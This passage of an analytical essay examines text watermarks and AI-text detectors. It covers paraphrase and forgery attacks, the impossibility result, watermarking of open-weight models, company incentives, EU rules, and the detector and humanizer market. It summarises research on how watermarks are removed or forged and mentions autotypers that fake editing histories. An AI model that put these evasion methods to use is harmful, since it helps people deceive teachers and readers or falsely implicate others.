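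Ghosal and colleagues also describe evidence that paraphrasing weakens a watermark without removing it, so a detector can still find it in a long enough text. If a paraphrase lowers the share of green tokens from 65% to 55%, the detector needs 1,800 tokens instead of 200 to reach the same z-score of 4.2.

More recent watermarks are still vulnerable to paraphrasing. *Improving Detection of Watermarked Language Models* (2025) found that detection was close to random after paraphrasing. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) tested a new watermark for models that send each token through only part of the network. After a single paraphrase, the detector caught 34.9% of one model's watermarked texts and 57.0% of another's, while flagging at most 1.1% of paraphrased texts that had no watermark.

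*LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) describes a way to leave a recognisable signature in a model's text by changing the model's internal activity as it writes. In its tests, the signature survived paraphrasing by DIPPER better than a green-list watermark did, particularly in free-form writing. But paraphrasing human text made it look slightly more like the model's, so an honest writer who used a paraphraser might be more likely to be falsely accused.

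### Forged evidence

Someone can also make human writing carry a watermark. Sadasivan and colleagues queried a watermarked model a million times and counted which words tended to follow each of 181 common English words. They built the resulting estimates of the green lists into a tool that helps a person choose green words. The detector's AUROC fell from 0.998 to 0.013, so it almost always rated the forged human texts as more likely to be watermarked than the model's own.

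The figure of one in 90,000 applies only to writers who don't know the lists, so it doesn't cover forgery by someone who does. Sadasivan and colleagues suggest that a forger could damage a company's reputation by writing offensive text that seems to come from its model.

A watermark's lists are harder to learn if they depend on more of the preceding text. With one preceding word, an attacker who uses only the 181 common words has 181 lists to estimate. With four, as in SynthID-Text, there are more than a billion combinations. But the watermark is also easier to erase, because changing one token can alter five scores (its own and those of the next four) instead of at most two.

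Forging a match in stored records is even easier. Sadasivan and colleagues describe a teacher who asks a chatbot to paraphrase a student's honest essay. The company stores the paraphrase, and a later search wrongly identifies the student's original as AI-generated. This worked every time in their test. If the company recorded when it generated each response, an investigator might show that the essay came first. A student who wrote an essay and then asked a chatbot to improve it would find this harder to show, because the stored response would predate the submission.

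### The impossibility result

*Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) proved that, under certain assumptions, an attacker can remove any watermark without lowering the quality of the text. The attacker doesn't need the key, or even to know which watermark the text carries.

The attack makes many small random changes, one after another, such as replacing a few words, and keeps each change only if the text is still at least as good as the original. The meaning may gradually change, but a student may not mind if the new essay would get the same grade. Because a watermark detector must rarely flag unmarked text, only a small share of all good essays on the topic can carry the watermark. If the changes lead to an essay that is close to a random choice among the good ones, it probably won't carry the watermark.

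The proof makes two main assumptions. The first is that the attacker can reliably judge the quality of text up to the level of the model's writing. The second is that the random changes preserve quality often enough, and reach the full range of good answers quickly enough, for the text to lose all connection with its starting point. Zhang and colleagues argue that both assumptions will become easier to satisfy as models improve, because a model that can write a good answer should also be able to recognise one.

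The researchers removed three watermarks from text by a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. The average z-score for the green-list watermark fell from 6.2 to 1.6, just below the threshold for a 5% false positive rate. Where the attack removed the watermark, GPT-4 rated the altered texts slightly worse than the originals, with an average score of −0.09 on a scale from −1 to 1.

Both assumptions did badly when Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues later tested them in *Sandcastles in the Storm* (2025). They altered texts up to 1,000 times and asked language models which of two originals each altered text had come from. The models identified the right original in all 4,555 tests, so the altered texts could still be traced to their originals. The best automatic judge of quality scored only 77% on a measure of agreement with people.

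Across three watermarks and seven ways of altering text, the attack succeeded 26% of the time on average. After people checked whether the altered texts were at least as good as the originals, the estimated success rate fell to about 10%. If the attacker could check the detector throughout and stop at the best moment, the success rate before human review would rise to 36%.

These results weaken the case that removal is inevitable, but a text can keep traces of its origin after it has lost its watermark. Rewriting one sentence at a time removed one of the watermarks in 75% of cases, which human review lowered to an estimated 49%. The reviewers were ten volunteers, who checked at most 20 texts for each combination of watermark and attack. Harel-Canada and colleagues expect that better automatic judges could make the attack work, and the judges they tested date from 2024 or earlier.

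The theorem also applies only to what Zhang and colleagues call *strong* watermarks, which nobody can remove without damaging the text. A *weak* watermark survives only certain changes, or perhaps only copying and pasting. Zhang and colleagues think weak watermarks could still help keep machine text out of training data and make cheating less convenient. A student who hands in a chatbot's answer unchanged would still be caught.

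### Short and predictable texts

A watermark needs a long enough text and a model with enough freedom in choosing each token. In a 25-token text, about 23 tokens must be green for z to reach 4.2, compared with 130 out of 200 in the longer example.

Predictable text is harder to watermark because the model has fewer useful choices between tokens. With a one-round tournament, about 290 tokens are enough for an average z of 4.2 if the model always chooses between two equally likely tokens. If one of them always has a 90% chance, it takes about 2,200 tokens. When a question has only one good answer in one standard format, the model has no choices that could carry a watermark.

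Dathathri and colleagues note that larger models tend to concentrate probability on fewer possible next tokens, and that training on human preferences can also reduce variety. Post-training can therefore make a model's text more predictable, which makes it easier to recognise but harder to watermark.

*Improving Detection of Watermarked Language Models* combined these clues by pairing a watermark detector with a RoBERTa classifier, whose accuracy depended little on how predictable the text was. The combination worked almost equally well on predictable and unpredictable text. But it helped very little after paraphrasing, which removed most of the watermark and weakened the other detectors too.

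### Models that anyone can download

A company can watermark text from a chatbot on its own servers because it controls the program that draws each token. When it releases a model's weights for download, users run that program themselves and can leave the watermark out. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025) tested methods that build the watermark into the weights instead, so that ordinary sampling produces marked text.

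One of these methods trains a model to imitate its own output with a green-list watermark. Gloaguen and colleagues applied it to Llama 2, altered the model in ways that users commonly do, and measured detection at a 5% false positive rate:

| Change to the model | Watermarked texts caught |
|---|---|
| None | 99% |
| Storing the weights with 4 bits each | 98–99% |
| Blending it equally with the unmarked original | 50% |
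| 500 steps of further training on maths problems | 75% |
| 500 steps of further training on general web text | 35% |
| 2,500 steps of further training on general web text | 22% |

Compression left the watermark almost untouched, but further training removed much of it. Users often train a downloaded model for a new task, so they can damage the watermark without meaning to.

Later work addresses particular weaknesses. *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (2026) presents the first watermark designed to survive when the watermarked model is merged with others. *OpenStamp* (2026) tests another method against further training and compression. It warns that after a model is trained on instructions, the watermark can remain strong in general text but weaken in the model's answers to instructions, which are the text a detector would need to recognise from a chatbot.

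Downloadable models also weaken the watermarks on other companies' chatbots. Krishna and colleagues expected a careful evader to use a private paraphraser, because a paraphrase from a watermarked chatbot would also be watermarked. Anyone can download one. Sadasivan and colleagues used DIPPER and Llama 2, both freely available without a watermark. Companies could add durable watermarks to every model they release from now on, but people would still have copies of the older ones.

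## Whether AI companies want their text to be detectable

Only the company that runs a model can watermark text as the model writes it or keep a record of all the model's answers. Premise 4 is that companies have no reason to do either. If that is true, the methods that would still work against a perfect imitation of human writing may never come into general use. But the premise has a weak form and a strong form, which imply different behaviour.

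### Indifference or concealment

In the weak form, a company gains nothing by making its text detectable, so it leaves out the watermark and ignores detectors. Outsiders can often recognise its text anyway, because post-training gives the text a style that commercial detectors have learned to recognise.

A company would have a reason to train its models against detectors only if it gained by making its text undetectable. Nicks and colleagues trained a small open model this way for a few hundred dollars. A leading developer could train against dozens of detectors at once and give the resulting model to every customer, including people who had never thought of evading detection.

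A developer that trained its models to evade detectors would have little reason to announce it, so the best evidence is how detectors score its models' text. Pangram made very few errors on leading models' unaltered text. If the developers of those models trained them against Pangram or a similar detector, the training failed. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) also concedes that AI models overuse the word "quietly" and the construction "this isn't [X], it's [Y]". Serious training against detectors would probably have removed such habits early.

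One result is weak evidence of the opposite. Binoculars tended to score two 2026 models' rewrites as more human than the originals, though the unusual prompt may explain that.

A company could also make its text harder to detect as a side effect of training its chatbot to write better prose. This happened when Chakrabarty and colleagues fine-tuned ChatGPT on authors' books.

Sellers of humanizers, by contrast, clearly have the stronger motive, because evasion is their product.

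### Who pays and who benefits

The case for premise 4 starts from the different interests of the people who use a chatbot and the people who read its output. A student may not want a teacher to know where an essay came from, and a business may not want customers to know that a machine wrote its advertisements. Teachers and readers would benefit from a watermark, but they don't pay for the chatbot.

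OpenAI surveyed people worldwide and, separately, ChatGPT users in April 2023, according to internal documents that The Wall Street Journal described in 2024. The programmer Willison (2024) quotes the main results. People worldwide supported the idea of an AI detection tool by four to one. Among ChatGPT users, 69% thought that technology for detecting cheating would lead to false accusations, and nearly 30% said they would use ChatGPT less if it had watermarks and a rival didn't.

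Willison concludes that watermarking hurts a company that adopts it and achieves little, since a determined cheat can switch to a model without a watermark. The claim that it achieves little is the weaker of the two, because many cheats may not bother to switch.

The 30% figure is the share of users who said they would use ChatGPT less if it had a watermark and other chatbots didn't, so it is evidence that no company wants to be the first to add one. If every major chatbot had a watermark, unhappy users would have fewer alternatives, although they could still download a model or buy a humanizer. A law that binds all the companies at once would therefore remove much of the disadvantage of watermarking. People also may not do what they tell a survey, and "less" could mean only slightly less.

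### OpenAI's classifier and its unreleased watermark

OpenAI has tried to help people detect machine text, with poor results. In January 2023 it released a free classifier for text from its own and other companies' models. OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023) reports that, on a "challenge set" of English texts, the classifier caught 26% of the AI-written texts and wrongly flagged 9% of the human ones. At those rates, if 100 of 1,000 student essays were machine-written, it would flag 26 of them along with 81 human-written essays, so about three-quarters of the students flagged would have written their own work.

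OpenAI warned users not to rely on the classifier as their main evidence and called it very unreliable on texts under 1,000 characters. It also partly conceded premise 1. People could edit text to evade the classifier, and although OpenAI could retrain it on successful attacks, the company thought it "unclear whether detection has an advantage in the long-term". OpenAI withdrew the classifier that July because of its low accuracy.

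Scott Aaronson, who co-authored the classifier, proposed a text watermark for OpenAI in 2022 that, according to Anthropic, belongs to the same family as SynthID-Text. By August 2024, Willison notes, OpenAI had had working prototypes for about two years, but it hadn't released a watermark.

After the newspaper's report, OpenAI explained its hesitation in an update to *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024). It described the watermark as highly accurate, and effective even when parts of a text were paraphrased. But the watermark was much less effective when the whole text was translated or reworded by another model, and OpenAI considered evasion "trivial" for bad actors. OpenAI had also prioritized images and audio, which it said were widely considered riskier.

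OpenAI also said it was worried that a watermark could stigmatise the use of AI as a writing tool by people who aren't native English speakers. This differs from the false positives that Liang and colleagues found, because the watermark would identify people who really had used a chatbot for help with their English. Readers might then treat them as if they had written none of the text themselves.

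OpenAI also pointed out that even a low false positive rate produces many errors across a large volume of text. At the green-list watermark's expected rate of 0.003%, a detector would wrongly flag about 1,100 of Turnitin's 38 million essays if people had written all of them.

TechSpot thought the user survey was probably the main reason for withholding the watermark. An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed the newspaper's report but attributed the delay to "the complexities involved" and the effects on other companies and users. In October 2026, OpenAI announced a text watermark for the European Union, citing European law. The technology still had serious weaknesses, which makes the technical reasons for the earlier delay look less decisive.

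### Reasons to mark text without a law

Google watermarked text before the European rules took effect, in a live test of SynthID-Text on Gemini's answers. InfoQ (2026) reports that Google has since built the system into Gemini's production infrastructure and released open-source versions of the text watermark. Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, reports that Google was marking most of its AI-generated text by August 2026.

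Users' ratings in the live test suggest that a watermark doesn't make a chatbot worse, but they don't resolve the worry in OpenAI's survey. A user who gives an answer a thumbs-up may still not want a teacher to trace it to Gemini.

Developers also have a selfish reason to recognise machine text, because they want to keep it out of their training data. For this purpose they can tolerate errors that would be unacceptable in a school. If a filter wrongly removes 1% of human-written web pages, the developer loses a little data and nobody is accused of anything. A filter that misses some machine text is still useful for removing what it catches.

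But a developer can filter its own text out of its training data while keeping its detector private. As Anthropic explains, each company has its own key, so one company's detector can't identify another's text. A company that wants clean training data therefore has a reason to want its rivals to use watermarks, and a weaker reason to use one itself. Companies would have to give each other access to their detectors to get the full benefit.

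A company might also hope that marking its text will win public trust. OpenAI's record suggests that this motive is stronger for some media than others. The company began adding signed provenance data to DALL·E 3 images in 2024. According to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026), it added SynthID watermarks to images in May 2026 and to audio in July, with a public tool for checking them. OpenAI marked text last, after the European deadline for new systems, and without a public detector. It may have seen less danger in text, as it said in 2024, or more resistance from its users.

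### What the law requires in December 2026

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI to mark its output, including text, so that a machine can identify it. According to the European Commission, the duty took effect on 2 August 2026, but systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply. It now covers both old and new systems. Information Age notes an exception for "very short text", where watermarks are unreliable.

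The Article also places duties on those who publish AI text. SCL's *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) explains that AI-generated text on matters of public interest must carry a clear label, which readers can see without a detector. A private student essay wouldn't normally fall under this rule, so a teacher would have to rely on the mark that the chatbot's maker adds.

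A voluntary code of practice, published in June, sets out how companies can comply. The European Commission (2026) reports that about 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July. Signatories to the section on marking include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The published list doesn't include xAI, DeepSeek or Alibaba. A company that hasn't signed must still obey the Act if it serves the European market, but it must find its own way to show that it complies.

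China's rules cover text too. DoNews' *用AI检测AIGC率，靠谱吗？* (2026), an article on whether AI detectors are reliable, describes a measure published in March 2025 that requires both visible and hidden labels on AI-generated text, images, audio and video. How much this helps detect AI-written essays depends on the kind of label. A watermark in the choice of words remains when someone copies only the words into a new document, but a notice beside a chatbot's answer or a tag in a file's metadata is lost.

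California's AI Transparency Act, as passed in 2024, requires large providers to put hidden disclosures in images, video and audio, but not in text.

A humanizer also generates text, so a seller with European customers may have the same duty as a chatbot company to mark its output. Marking the output would make the product much less attractive to those customers. Regulators may find the rule much harder to enforce against many small sellers than against a few well-known developers.

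### How Anthropic and OpenAI comply

Anthropic and OpenAI both give the AI Act as their reason for watermarking text, but they apply the watermark differently. The table combines Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* with the account by Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, of OpenAI's plans in October:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
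| Text from the company's own apps | Watermark worldwide | Watermark in the EU only, for eligible users |
| Text that other businesses generate through the company's programming interface | Watermark worldwide | Watermark only if the business turns it on |
| Access to the detector | Eligible organisations, including schools and news media | Approved researchers and expert organisations |

OpenAI's plan fits the weak form of premise 4 well. OpenAI leaves its watermark off by default where the law doesn't require one. Reece (2026) quotes its stated reason, that a regional launch gives it "room to learn from real-world use and feedback". The caution has some basis, since OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) describes text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations.

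Anthropic says it watermarks text worldwide because it has no durable way yet to limit the watermark to one region, and that it will keep evaluating other approaches. That makes the worldwide watermark weaker evidence against the premise than it first appears. Still, outside Europe, Claude's text carries a watermark and ChatGPT's usually doesn't, which is close to the situation in OpenAI's survey. If nearly a third of users really care about this difference, some of Anthropic's customers now have a reason to switch.

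Claude's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, and Anthropic has also added it to models released before August. In six older models, the watermark may be unreliable when a customer changes the settings that control how the model samples tokens. Anthropic warns that heavy editing, translation or paraphrasing can remove the watermark, so a missing watermark doesn't show that a person wrote the text.

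OpenAI's watermark, textGrain, has similar limits. Rijo reports OpenAI's own results at a target false positive rate of 1%. The detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token psychology passages and 95% of 400-token ones. It did substantially worse on mathematics, where the model has less choice of words. Detection fell to 17% after 25% of the words in a text had changed.

At that rate, if all 100 machine-written essays in the class of 1,000 came from a model with the watermark and had been edited this much, a school would catch 17 of them. It would also flag about 9 essays students wrote themselves, so over a third of the accused would be innocent. OpenAI said its 2024 watermark was effective against paraphrasing of parts of a text but published no figures, so it is hard to tell whether textGrain is weaker or the newer test was harder.

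A legal duty to mark text gives companies a reason to satisfy regulators, but not necessarily to build the most durable watermark they can. Still, companies have begun to compete somewhat on quality. On 2 December 2026, the day the transition period ended, Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca* presented a new watermark and detector. On 256-token texts, the detector found 91% to 95% of the watermarked answers at a target false positive rate of 0.1%. In Mistral's tests, it beat both SynthID-Text and textGrain when the watermarks reduced variety equally.

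To reduce that loss, Mistral gave its system several hidden sets of keys, and the system chooses one at random for each request. Mistral's figures can't be compared directly with OpenAI's because the texts differ and each company tested its own product. But a company that competes on how well others can detect its text is hardly behaving as premise 4 predicts, even if the law prompted it to start.

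### Restricted detectors

Users can get watermarked text without having a way to check for the watermark. Rijo reports that OpenAI has kept its text detector off the public web because it might miss watermarks or produce false positives. The restriction also keeps people who want to evade detection from seeing the detector's scores, which partly answers Tewari's objection that a useful detector has to be public. But a university that wants to check for text from every major chatbot would need access to several companies' detectors, each with its own false positives.

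A watermark can also survive in text that a person mostly wrote. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) raises the case of a communications team that uses Claude to tidy up or translate a press release it drafted. Anthropic says light proofreading changes so few words that there may be too little of Claude's text to detect. A translation does carry a watermark, because Claude chooses every word.

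Anthropic acknowledges that its watermark can't distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited. A student who writes an essay in Spanish and has Claude translate it into English may therefore get the same detection result as someone who asked Claude for the whole essay. OpenAI raised this problem about non-native speakers in 2024, and better detection can't solve it. A school would have to decide whether translation is allowed, and ask the student for the Spanish draft.

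Some users object to any watermark. Daring Fireball's *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing* (2026) argues that a writing tool shouldn't sacrifice any clarity or quality to embed hidden clues about where text came from. Reece calls the effort "largely misguided" and hopes OpenAI's version won't spread beyond Europe. Anthropic says its internal tests found no effect on quality, and Google's live test supports that for a similar watermark. But these complaints show that a watermark can damage a company's reputation with paying users, even if it increases public trust.

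### The market for detectors and humanizers

Independent detector companies don't share the chatbot makers' conflict, because their customers pay for detection. Demand has grown quickly. DoNews cites an industry report that counted about 85 detection platforms in 2024 and 247 in 2026. DoNews also reports that GPTZero had 19 million users and $30 million in annual revenue three years after its launch. A company with that income can afford to keep retraining its detector, as it would need to under the weak conclusion.

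The same report puts the average accuracy of text detection at 94.3%, up from 90.1%. This average may be a poor guide to how well detectors perform on humanized text, because results vary so much between humanizers.

In June 2026, Superhuman, formerly Grammarly, agreed to buy GPTZero. Superhuman says its own AI detector is one of its fastest-growing products, and that demand has spread from schools to recruitment, publishing and law. It plans to combine GPTZero's knowledge of AI writing with its own data on how people write. That data could address a weakness, since a detector needs varied human text to avoid false accusations.

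Superhuman sells tools for both evading and detecting AI-generated text. *AI cheating tools are winning. Detection isn't the point* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's Grammarly can generate text, "humanise" it and rewrite phrases that might trigger a detector, while its "authorship" tool checks a document's history for signs of AI. The detector GPTZero can also write a complete paper with citations. Jenny Maxwell, who runs education at Superhuman, called the race between detection and evasion "ultimately, a dead end".

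Owning both a detector and a humanizer would let Superhuman use the humanizer's output to train GPTZero, as Pangram did with other companies' humanizers. Superhuman could also use GPTZero's scores to train the humanizer, with no limit on queries, although teachers would have little reason to pay for GPTZero if they found out.

Even an ordinary company with a public detector can earn money both from honest students who want reassurance and from dishonest ones who need feedback to evade detection. DoNews describes Chinese students who run their own theses through a detector, make the writing worse until the score falls, and then submit the result. One student complained that the revised thesis might pass the detector but not the supervisor. Some of the students hadn't used AI and wanted to avoid a false accusation.

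Schools can look for other evidence, such as a document's editing history. An editing history cleared a student at the University of California, Davis, in 2023, after GPTZero had classified an exam answer as probably AI-written. But Constantin describes "autotypers", programs that enter a finished essay into a document over several hours, with fake typos and corrections, so that the history looks like a person's work.
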